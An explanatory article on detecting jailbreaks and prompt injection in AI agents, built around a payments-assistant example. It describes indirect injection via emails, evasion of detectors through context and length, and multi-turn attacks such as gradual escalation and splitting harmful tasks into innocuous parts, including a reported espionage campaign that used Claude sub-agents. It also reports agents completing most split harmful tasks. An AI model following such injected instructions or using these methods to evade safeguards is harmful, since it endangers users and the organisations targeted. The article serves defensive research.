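# Detecting jailbreaks and prompt injection in AI agent systems

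## Agents, safety layers and the two kinds of attacker

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading what they return until a task is done. The tools may search the web, open files, read a mailbox or prepare a bank payment. Agents may face two kinds of attacker. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to do what its safety rules forbid. In prompt injection, someone who never talks to the agent plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, hoping to turn it from its user's task. Developers put safety layers around and inside the model to stop harmful output and actions. A detector is a safety layer that reads part of an interaction and decides whether to flag it, and how much it can catch depends on which part it reads.

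### One pass through the loop

An AI assistant at a small company might have access to the company mailbox and a tool that prepares payments. A bookkeeper might ask it to summarise the week's supplier emails and prepare the payments that are due.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps fit the payments assistant. The model's input starts with the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and a list of the available tools, followed by the bookkeeper's message. The program that runs the agent sends this input to the model, which produces either a final reply or a request for a tool call, in this case a mailbox search. The program runs the search, appends the resulting emails to the input, and sends it all back to the model. The model then picks the next action, such as opening an attachment or preparing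 a payment. The loop ends when the model replies to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

All of that makes up one turn, meaning one user message and the model's reply to it. Bolin points out that a turn may contain hundreds of tool calls. When the bookkeeper writes again, the model receives the earlier messages and tool results along with her new message, so the input keeps growing. When it nears the limit of the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. A detector that starts reading late in a long task may therefore never receive the original emails, unless the developer has kept a copy.

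### One string of text, with labels

The model receives all this as one continuous string. *Harmony Response Format* (OpenAI, 2025), a guide to the format OpenAI used to train its gpt-oss models, prints one such string in full. Each message consists of a start marker, a short header that names a role, the content and an end marker. The example contains the system message, the developer's instructions, a user's question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's reasoning, its call to a weather tool, and the tool's answer that it is sunny and 20 degrees. The string ends with the opening of a new assistant message, which the model has to complete. Only these markers separate the weather report from the developer's instructions in the format. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that other model families use quite different markers for the same roles, so a detector that works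 on the raw string has to take the model family into account.

The labels also rank messages by authority. In Harmony, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives tool messages no authority by default.

A label identifies the channel a text came through, though, which can be a poor guide to who wrote it. Codex, for example, adds a message under the user label that describes the agent's working folder, although no user typed it. The *Model Spec* defines the user role as input from end users "or a catch-all for data" that the model needs. Similarly, a single tool label covers all the results of a mailbox search, so emails from a longtime supplier and a stranger arrive under the same label. The developer has to supply provenance,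 the record of who or what produced each piece of text, some other way. Models also rely on the labels less than the ranking requires. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured the internal states of several models and found that a passage's style influenced the role they assigned to it more than its label did.

### Who the adversary is

A threat model states who the attacker is and what that person can do. Anthropic's developer guide *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* distinguishes two threat models: jailbreaks, in which the user is the adversary, and prompt injection, in which the user is honest and a third party is the adversary. For example, a bookkeeper who tries to talk the assistant into forging supplier invoices is attempting a jailbreak. If a stranger sends the company an email containing text aimed at the assistant, the stranger is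 attempting an injection and the bookkeeper is the victim.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this second form indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They showed that once an application fetches outside text, an attacker with no access of their own can reach other people's sessions.

The word "indirect" is needed because some writers, including Anthropic, also speak of direct prompt injection when the user is the attacker, which overlaps with jailbreaking. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes both attacks as conflicts of rank. In a jailbreak, user text is meant to override the system's rules, and in an injection, tool text is meant to override the user's instructions. This is mostly right, but it ties each attacker to a channel. In an example from OpenAI's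 *Model Spec*, a user pastes in an article for the assistant to summarise, and the article ends with a stray instruction about the user's mailbox. A check that only compared ranks would let the instruction through because it carries the user label, even though the user didn't write it and probably didn't notice it. OpenAI wants the assistant to summarise the article, point out the instruction and ask the user about it.

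Jailbreaks and prompt injections require different evidence to detect. A jailbreak often leaves something harmful in the request or the answer, which a detector can look for. An injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a message or paying a bill, and be wrong only because of who gave it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to, such as developers and users. Sending the agent an email does not make a supplier a principal, though the interests of third parties still count.

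Jailbreaks and injections also call for different responses. For jailbreaks, Anthropic advises developers to warn repeat offenders and to consider throttling or banning them. For injections, it advises withholding the suspect text from the model and perhaps telling the user about the attempt. A system that confuses the two could suspend the bookkeeper for an injection that a stranger sent her.

OpenAI's list of risks has moved towards the same split. In 2025 the *Model Spec* listed deception by third parties under "misaligned goals", alongside misunderstandings of the task. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, but third-party manipulation and harmful user or developer instructions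 now have separate entries.

### "Please pay this invoice today"

Suppose one of the supplier emails contains that sentence. The same wording can be a legitimate instruction, data or an attack, depending on what the bookkeeper asked for and who wrote it. If she told the assistant to prepare payment for whatever approved suppliers bill, the sentence is part of the task, because she has given those suppliers limited authority. If she asked only for a summary, the sentence is data, and the assistant should report it without preparing a payment. If a stranger wrote it to move money to an account the company has never dealt with, it is an attack.

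*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) puts this in symbols. A message is a piece of content $m$ with a privilege level $\ell(m)$, and the levels stand in the order

$$\text{system} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool}.$$

A context $C$ is the sequence of such messages in chronological order. Each message $m_i$ has an instruction component $\psi_I(m_i, C)$, the behaviour it calls for, and a data component $\psi_D(m_i, C)$, the content that the model should process without acting on it. Both components depend on the context as well as the message. The paper's example is also an email, whose instruction component changes with the surrounding messages even though its wording stays the same. On this account, a detector that receives only $m_i$ lacks the context it needs.

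Forbidding agents to follow any text that comes from a tool would break a good deal of legitimate work. A programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the instructions in the project's README file. The 2025 *Model Spec* therefore advises agents to ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. An emailed instruction to pay an invoice would usually fall in the last group.

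### Where a detector can stand

The earliest check is on the user's message, before the agent starts work, to determine whether the content is harmful. Anthropic suggests giving the message to a small, cheap model that answers yes or no.

A second detector can check tool output, which planted text can enter by many routes, before the agent reads it. It should look for instructions that the text's source has no authority to give, rather than for harmful content, because a planted instruction may look harmless. In Anthropic's suggested screen, a small model judges whether the output contains instructions meant to redirect the assistant or make it do things the user did not request, regardless of how likely they are to succeed. If the screen flags something, the program gives the agent an error or a stripped summary instead of the raw text. Oddly, the template that Anthropic prints passes along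 only the tool output, so the small model has to decide whether the user requested an action without seeing the user's request, which it would need to judge the invoice email.

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes Prompt Shields, a commercial detector for outside content, which the company trained on known injection techniques in several languages. In a post on Claude Opus 4.5's resistance to prompt injection, Anthropic reports scanning all untrusted content that enters the model's context when the agent works in a browser.

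Later in the pipeline, a detector can read the model's answer. Like a screen on the request, it checks for harm, but it can judge what the model wrote instead of having to predict it. It can also look for signs that an injection has worked, such as a summary of supplier emails that unexpectedly recommends a new bank account.

A system can also check the action the model proposes. The model only requests a tool call and the program carries it out, so a check between the two steps can stop a payment the user did not authorise. The check can read the payee and the amount without identifying which email, if any, prompted the request, but it does need some record of what the user allowed. The 2025 *Model Spec* proposes one, with fields for permitted tools, a latest time and a maximum cost. A person can also do the checking. Microsoft gives the example of Copilot in Outlook, which drafts an email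 that the user must approve and send. Such approvals interrupt the user, and OpenAI warns that too many trivial confirmations could train users to approve everything.

The last place to detect an attack is in the stored logs. A detector that reads them runs too late to stop a payment, but it can compare many sessions and look for patterns that the live checks missed. Microsoft sends alerts from Prompt Shields to a portal where security teams can connect them into a single incident.

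Microsoft also separates defences that only lower the odds of an attack from those that rule one out, for instance by denying the agent access to certain files. It puts Prompt Shields in the first group and calls detecting indirect injection with certainty an open research problem. Because detectors make mistakes, buyers and builders need ways to state the error rate.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the company tests a detector on 1,000 emails, 50 of which carry planted instructions.

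| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with planted instructions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless emails | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 40 of 59, or about 68%. So nearly a third of the alarms are false, even though the detector flags only one harmless email in fifty, and that share would be higher if attacks were rarer than in this test.

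F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \approx 0.73.$$

It drops sharply if either precision or recall is poor. It also ignores the 931 harmless emails that the detector rightly let through, and it gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a company that loses far more from a stolen payment than from a delayed one.

Many detectors produce a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which an input is flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting half. A score of 1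 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at the threshold a company would find acceptable, because the area includes thresholds at which the detector would flag half the emails in a mailbox.

Tests of whole agents often report an attack success rate instead, the share of attacks that end with the agent doing what the attacker wanted. This differs from the false-negative rate, since the model may ignore an instruction that the detector missed. Anthropic ran an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques against Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, in a browser. The attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic had improved both the detectors and the way the system steers the model after a flag, so it is impossible to tell from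 these figures how much of the gain came from better detection.

Someone has to label the test emails as harmful or harmless before anyone can compute the detection rates. To label the email about the invoice, that person would need the bookkeeper's request and the company's list of suppliers. If the test set doesn't include both, the person can't tell which row of the table the email belongs in.

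## Why a message judged alone can mislead a detector

A detector that receives only the text of an email lacks the same information as a person who labels the email without seeing the bookkeeper's request. If the same words occur in both harmless and harmful sessions, the detector can't tell them apart and will misclassify some, even with more training data or a larger model.

### The unavoidable error

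Suppose 1,000 sessions of the payments assistant end in the same message, "Please pay this invoice today", and 10 of them are attempted frauds. A detector that receives only this message has to give the same verdict in every session. It can either flag all 1,000, which catches the 10 frauds but raises 990 false alarms, or let them all through and miss every fraud.

Randomizing the verdict doesn't help. A detector that flags the message with probability $q$ will on average raise $990q$ false alarms and miss $10(1-q)$ frauds. Its false-positive rate is $q$ and its false-negative rate is $1-q$, so the two always add up to 1, as they would if it ignored the message and flagged at random. The developer can still choose the less harmful kind of error. Flagging everything does less harm than flagging nothing only if a missed fraud is more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

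In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call a message ambiguous if it meets three conditions. In some harmless conversation, answering it is useful and refusing it is useless. In some harmful conversation, answering it completes the harm and refusing it prevents the harm. The message is also innocuous by itself, whatever the answer. They prove that if such a message exists, no defence that receives only the current message can guarantee zero failures and still be of any use in the harmless conversation. A fixed window of recent messages doesn't solve the problem in general, because the message that shows whether the conversation is harmful may lie just outside it. In an agent's task with hundreds of tool results, for example, the last ten messages may not include the user's request.

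The theorem requires zero failures. Most companies would accept some, but the arithmetic above shows that even then, reducing one kind of error increases the other. It is harder to say how many messages are ambiguous in practice. A message that hardly ever occurs in harmless sessions can safely count as harmful wherever it appears. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that ambiguity is common. It divides 91 tasks that models refuse into 365 pieces of functionality and collects 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces.

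### What source, history and task add

Suppose the detector also sees the sender's record, and 40 of the 1,000 invoices come from senders the company has never paid, including 9 of the 10 frauds. Flagging those 40 produces 31 false alarms and misses one fraud. The false-positive rate is now about 3% and the false-negative rate is 10%, and no detector could achieve both from the message alone.

The remaining fraud might come from a real supplier's hacked mailbox, in which case the sender's record would count in its favour. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, warn that trusting a source does not authorise every instruction it contains. The user's task and the company's policy limit whatever authority the supplier has. A detector could catch this fraud from the thread's history if an earlier email had changed the supplier's bank details. It could also catch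 it from the task if the bookkeeper had asked only for a summary and the agent was about to prepare a payment.

Chang and colleagues classify an injection together with the user's task and the system's rules, so the same sentence can get different labels in different systems. They also describe attacks split across several documents, none of which is suspicious by itself. Even a detector that knows the user's task and the source of each document may miss these attacks if it inspects each document separately, because it would need to connect them.

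### Message shape is a weak substitute

A detector that judges a message alone has to rely on the message's role label, position, format and tell-tale phrases, most of which attackers control.

Models identify a message's role more by its style than by its role label, even though the label seems the safest signal because the program that runs the agent writes it. Ye and colleagues found this by wrapping identical web text in different role labels and training simple classifiers, called role probes, on the models' internal states. Because only the label varied, the probes could learn nothing else. The researchers then wrapped real users' messages in tool labels, as if a web page had returned them. Across four models, the probes still gave the user role a probability of 76–88%, and the tool role never got more than 20%.

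The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the planted command worked 2% of the time when the probes rated it least like user text and 70% of the time when they rated it most like user text. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Ye and colleagues tested models that carry out tasks, not detectors, but a detector built on a language model could plausibly make the same mistake. Ordinary code that reads the true label can't make this mistake, but the label identifies only the channel the text came through.

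Phrases are no more dependable. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, and kept the same threshold for other kinds of text.

| Detector | Harmless prompts with trigger words: flagged | Jailbreak prompts: missed | Planted instructions with harmless wording: missed |
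|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 46% | 14% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M parameters | 19% | 1% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M parameters | 13% | 8% | 97% |

The detectors did well on jailbreak prompts, which resemble the data they were built to catch. The first column comes from NotInject, a benchmark of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) explains the reason for testing on such prompts. A detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text may look strong while blocking many realistic harmless prompts.

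The planted instructions in the last column asked for changes such as a translation or a different encoding of the output. Users often ask for translations, so the instruction is an attack only because it came from the document instead of the user. Biswas left out other planted instructions, such as requests for a book recommendation, because a detector would arguably be right not to flag them. The distinction is weak, since a request for a translation looks just as ordinary. The detectors could have avoided some of these misses because they received the surrounding document, but none received the user's task.

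*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same problem for a partly overlapping set of detectors, which could not flag some successful injections out of context without raising significantly more false alarms.

### The same conversations with and without history

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, measured what history adds by running a detector over the same conversations twice. Their detector, JDPI, starts with an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. They trained the encoder to place harmful texts near each other and far from harmless ones. They then sorted the texts of each class into clusters and kept the centre of each cluster as a prototype. If a new text lies at distance $d_h$ from the nearest harmful prototype and $d_b$ from the nearest harmless one, its score is

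$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}},$$

where $T$ controls how sharply the score responds to the difference. JDPI flags the text if the score reaches a threshold.

The test set had 896 conversations, 568 of them harmful. Of the 328 harmless ones, 160 contained harmful or toxic vocabulary but had harmless goals. At each turn, the detector received only the current user message in one run and all the user's messages so far in the other. If the detector flagged any turn, the whole conversation counted as blocked.

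| Detector and input | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDPI, current message | 77.23% | 51.22% | 6.34% |
| JDPI, accumulated history | 89.29% | 21.95% | 4.23% |
| Comparison classifier, either input | 63.39% | 100% | 0% |

Adding conversation history reduced false alarms from 168 conversations to 72 and misses from 36 to 24. A developer usually has to accept more of one error to reduce the other, so a drop in both suggests that the history contained information missing from the single messages.

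The high false-positive rates are partly due to the blocking rule, which gives the detector a new chance to raise a false alarm at every turn. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of harmless messages, independently of each other, it would block about 41% of harmless five-message conversations.

The result comes from one dataset, whose attacks all use word-substitution ciphers, and the encoder was adapted to that dataset. Part of the gain may also come from how Qiu and Li chose the threshold. They used complete prompts, each containing a whole request, and an accumulated history resembles those prompts more than a single message does. Even with history, JDPI blocked more than a fifth of the harmless conversations, which few companies would tolerate.

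The comparison classifier used the same encoder with a conventional trained classifier on top. It flagged every conversation in both runs, so its accuracy equals the share of conversations that were harmful. Yet it had been more accurate than JDPI on complete prompts. The most likely cause is its threshold, which Qiu and Li also chose on complete prompts and kept for the replay. Adding conversation history can't help a detector that is so poorly calibrated for its input that every conversation scores above the threshold.

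Biswas found the opposite failure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model used as a detector. It usually ranked planted instructions above harmless documents (AUROC 0.909), but it missed 80.5% of them at the threshold set on direct prompts.

### Theoretical limits and their assumptions

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that even a very good filter cannot guarantee that no harmful text gets out. They write a forbidden text as $w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n)$, where every part $e_i$ is permitted and $S$ is the structure that joins them. A user can request each part in a separate conversation and join them afterwards, so a filter that judges one output at a time never receives $w$.

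This requires a user who knows $S$ and knows which parts to ask for. In the extreme case the parts are letters of the alphabet, and anyone who can arrange those into the forbidden text doesn't need the model. The method is therefore more dangerous the more work the parts save the user. Keeping a history across conversations would help only if the provider can tell which requests belong together, and Sun and colleagues show that an attacker may be able to prevent that.

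Glukhov and colleagues add two results about filters that judge meaning. The first uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, so they concede that it does not strictly apply to real computers, but checking what a program does is still difficult in practice.

The second argument holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which transformations the user can undo. Any innocent-looking output might then be a transformed version of a forbidden text, so a consistent filter has to forbid everything or permit everything. This worst-case argument gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. It also covers only filters that read the output alone,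 so it doesn't apply directly to exchange classifiers, which judge an answer together with the request that led to it.

Even a filter that has the whole prompt may lack the computing time to understand it, as Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a known amount of computation to solve. A model with enough computing time can solve such a puzzle and read a harmful instruction hidden in it, but a filter with much less time than the model can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

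The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a harmful one among them, and that the filter runs without access to the model's internals. It also requires a model built to solve the puzzle and follow the instructions inside, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. They prove a related result for outputs that holds even against filters that run longer than the model, but in that proof they construct both the model and the standard of harm.

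Ball and colleagues' theorems show that no filter outside a model works for every possible model. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe. The theorems don't establish how often a particular filter will fail on a particular model, so that still has to be measured.

### Context can mislead too

Adding context can make a detector less accurate. In principle, a detector could ignore whatever is irrelevant, but real detectors often don't. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. Five detectors (three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models) judged 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages did not change whether a request was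 harmful, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

On average, 10.9% of the verdicts on requests changed, with a range of 3% to 24% across detectors, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the detectors judged answers, 8.4% of the verdicts changed. She et al. labelled 150 of these cases by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. A single passage was enough to cause much of the damage, so length can't be the main explanation.

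A repeat of the test used 1,569 harmless requests. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but only a third of the changes were for the worse. The harmless passages seem to have pushed verdicts towards "safe" in general, which corrects false alarms on harmless requests but makes the detector miss harmful ones.

Simple remedies did little. More reasoning reduced the larger gpt-oss model's changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. Telling the detectors to ignore the passages reduced the changes in several cases, but for four of the five detectors, a larger share of the changed verdicts on requests were changes for the worse. The study used only one collection of documents, so other material might have a larger or smaller effect.

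Biswas saw a similar effect with planted instructions. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 inside a document. To rule out length as the cause, Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. They averaged 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding.

Detectors also miss more harmful content when the text is longer. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 detector configurations on harmful passages hidden in harmless text. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, average recall fell from 76% to 25%. When copies of the harmful passage replaced the harmless text, recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the harmless text diluting the harmful passage.

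A developer therefore has to choose what context to provide, and some checks on an agent's actions deliberately leave out tool output. Chen and colleagues got better results by cutting long inputs into chunks and judging each one. That works when a single passage is harmful on its own, as in their test, but it can miss harm that comes only from the combination of passages.

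## Harmful requests assembled across turns

In multi-turn assembly, a user spreads a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks harmless alone. The user can escalate gradually by building on the model's earlier answers, split a task into ordinary-looking parts, or place the request inside a role or a story. Attackers often combine these methods.

### Gradual escalation

The user starts with a harmless question on a related subject and moves towards the harmful one in small steps, each building on what the model has just written. The best-known version is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in 2024. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write a conversation of this kind as

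$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the model's answer, and $H_{t-1}$ is everything that both sides wrote before. A detector that receives only $q_t$ has less to go on than the model it protects. Late in the conversation, $q_t$ may simply ask for more detail on the last answer, and the harmful subject may appear only in $H_{t-1}$. The whole record contains that subject and the steps that led to it.

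A detector has to read the model's answers as well as the user's questions. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Turn Too Late* that the same series of questions can leave a user with general background or with working instructions, depending on how the model replies. A move from general to specific questions is weak evidence of an attack by itself, because honest users also do this when learning a technical subject.

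### Splitting a task into parts

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a task into parts, which can be spread across separate conversations. The parts accomplish a harmful goal together, but none of them does so alone. Glukhov and colleagues described this method for forbidden texts, and decomposition attacks apply it to whole tasks. Similarly, reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text for the model to rejoin.

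When a harmful request is split across turns, a detector that inspects one message at a time receives a series of ordinary technical or clerical jobs. To measure how ordinary these jobs can look, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories, cloud storage and chat. A language model then split each task into an average of six parts, separating operations from the details that would make them harmful. For example, adding a row to a database is routine unless it is a backdated row in an audit log.

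Three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, judged the parts one by one and called about 97% of them benign. Manual labels for 150 parts matched the guard models' labels 95–99% of the time, so better judgment of single messages would not have helped much.

The whole record shows how the parts connect, for instance when one job writes a file and a later job sends it somewhere. That record may have to come from system logs rather than a conversation. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the agent's history after every part, to imitate an attacker who uses a different account each time. Only changes to files and databases carried over, so a detector would have needed the file and database logs to connect the parts.

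### Roles and stories

A user can also give the model a character to play, set the request in a story, or claim a job that would make the request legitimate. Inspecting a single message may cover only the opening, which sets up a frame that novelists, teachers and security testers also use, or only a later message that depends on the frame without repeating it. A detector with the whole record can compare the frame with the requests that follow. It is suspicious if a story loses its plot and characters while the technical questions get more exact, or if a security test keeps moving on to new organisations.

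Even the whole record can't establish who the user is, because a real security tester and an impostor may send the same messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about biology. It argues that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields where the same work can heal or harm, and that providers also need information about the account and the institution behind it.

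### One message against the whole history

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared monitors that read different amounts of the same conversations. They took 582 harmful tasks that other researchers had already split into sub-requests, with a median of seven per task, and had the model Gemma 4 play both the agent and its tools. They then labelled a "harm window" in each conversation, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the overall goal. In one conversation about stolen passwords, the window runs from message 25 to 68.

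| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Recall, at a false-positive rate of at most 10% | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole history, judging the combined intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole history, judging the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |

Giving the monitor the conversation history raised recall by 16 to 18 percentage points. The single-message monitor still did far better than expected from the guard models' 97% benign verdicts. It read the agent's messages instead of the user's, and in many of these conversations the agent did something openly harmful well before the end. Kothamasu and colleagues designed the parts of their requests to avoid such openly harmful steps. The scores in the table come from Gemma 4 judging conversations it had written itself.

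The last column is low mainly because the monitors flagged too early, often at preparatory steps that caused no harm. The monitor that judged combined intent often flagged the user's message just before the window opened. If those flags are counted, it scores as well as the monitor that judged actions. An early flag is useful if it triggers closer checks, but if it ends the session, the system stops people who have not yet done anything harmful.

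### From human testers to newer models

Until 2024, researchers mostly tested defences with automated attacks that fit into one message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead asked experienced testers to attack four defences through a chat window, over as many turns as they liked. All four defences changed how a small model, Llama 3 8B, behaves, and the researchers added no external detector. Up to three testers worked on each of 240 harmful requests, and each tester had at most 30 minutes per request. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier checked the successes.

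Against three of the defences, the human testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. The fourth, Cygnet, had stopped every automated attack in its developers' tests, but the human testers got past it on 70.4% of the requests. Li and colleagues caution against comparing those two results directly, because the set-ups differed.

Later models resist conversational attacks better. Zhang and colleagues allowed each attack at most ten interactions with the target and counted a success only if three automated judges agreed. Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of 159 harmful requests against GPT-4o and on 18.3% against GPT-5. XTeaming, in which several models plan and adjust the conversation, succeeded on 59.8% against GPT-4o and 25.2% against GPT-5.

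Kothamasu and colleagues tested how seven agents respond to harmful tasks given whole or split into parts. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026 and since superseded. Six of the seven refused 88–96% of the tasks when given them whole. When given the same tasks in parts, these six refused at least one part in only 6–17% of cases. The share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to 43–68%, and most of the remaining failures were technical errors, not refusals.

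A small model with its safety training removed did not refuse any of the tasks when given them whole, but it completed none of them. An attacker therefore gains by splitting a task into parts for a stronger model that would refuse the whole task.

### A distinct weakness, or more tries?

One explanation for these results is that spreading intent over turns exploits a distinct weakness. Safety training and filters work best when a single message states the harm, and a conversation lets the attacker avoid ever writing that message. The rival explanation is that a longer conversation mostly gives the attacker more tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

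$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 5\%$, ten tries succeed about 40% of the time and fifty tries about 92%, without any special weakness to multi-turn attacks.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the number of tries matters by running five published attacks twice. The generous setting followed each attack's original design, with up to 50 interactions. The limited setting allowed ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, with each attack using its own judge, the success rates were:

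| Attack | Generous | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |

Extra tries accounted for much of the success of three of the attacks, but almost none of Crescendo's. Lenient scoring explains part of the remaining success. In the generous setting, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0% when all three judges had to agree.

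This supports the more-tries explanation for some attacks but doesn't settle the question, because ten interactions are still a conversation and the comparison includes no single-message attack with the same number of tries. Li and colleagues' study has a similar gap. About 92% of their successful jailbreaks of the 240 requests took more than one turn, but testers were free to use several, so some of those jailbreaks might have worked in one. A tester could also make many tries in 30 minutes. Li and colleagues suggest a follow-up that limits testers to a single turn.

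Extra attempts can't easily explain the results on split tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues counted a refusal if the agent declined any part of a task, so splitting gave the agent more chances to refuse, yet it refused far less often. The evidence for a distinct weakness is therefore much stronger for splitting than for gradual escalation.

The two explanations call for different detectors. If the weakness is distinct, a detector has to read the history and judge whether the messages together make a harmful request. Detectors that read whole conversations also need suitable training or instructions to use that history. Shen and colleagues gave Llama Guard the full dialogue and the model's next answer, and it still missed 99.8% of the harmful conversations in their test.

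If the number of tries matters most, a detector can judge each message separately, but the system has to remember the results. Suppose that 5% of tries succeed without a flag, 20% raise a flag, and the rest fail unnoticed. A system that only blocks flagged tries will eventually lose to a patient attacker. One that closes the account at the first flag limits the attacker's chance of success to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.20} = 20\%,$$

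however many tries the attacker planned. This rule would be hard on honest users, though, because every further message brings another chance of a false alarm, as in Qiu and Li's test. A provider would probably want several flags or a human review before closing an account, and an attacker can always open another one.

A detector may well need to take into account past attack attempts as well as the current conversation. Shen and colleagues trained a detector, TurnGate, to judge each answer together with the conversation so far, then tested it against an adaptive attacker. The attacker succeeded 26% of the time after one round of probing and nearly 68% after five.

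### Tools, files and sub-agents

Agents give an attacker more places to put the parts of a harmful request. An agent can save an intermediate result in a file, read it hours later through another tool, or pass a task to a sub-agent, which is a separate run of a model with its own context. In the payments assistant, one sub-agent might read the mailbox, another update the supplier list and a third prepare payments. The third may receive only a payee and an amount, with nothing to show whether the supplier is real. A check on the handover therefore needs the original request as well as the payee and amount.

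A campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used this arrangement. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group broke into a handful of them.

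The human operators chose the targets and built a framework around Claude. The framework split each attack into technical jobs that looked legitimate in isolation and assigned them to Claude sub-agents. The operators also falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms doing defensive testing. Their framework tracked each attack across sessions, so the fullest record of it was in the attackers' own software.

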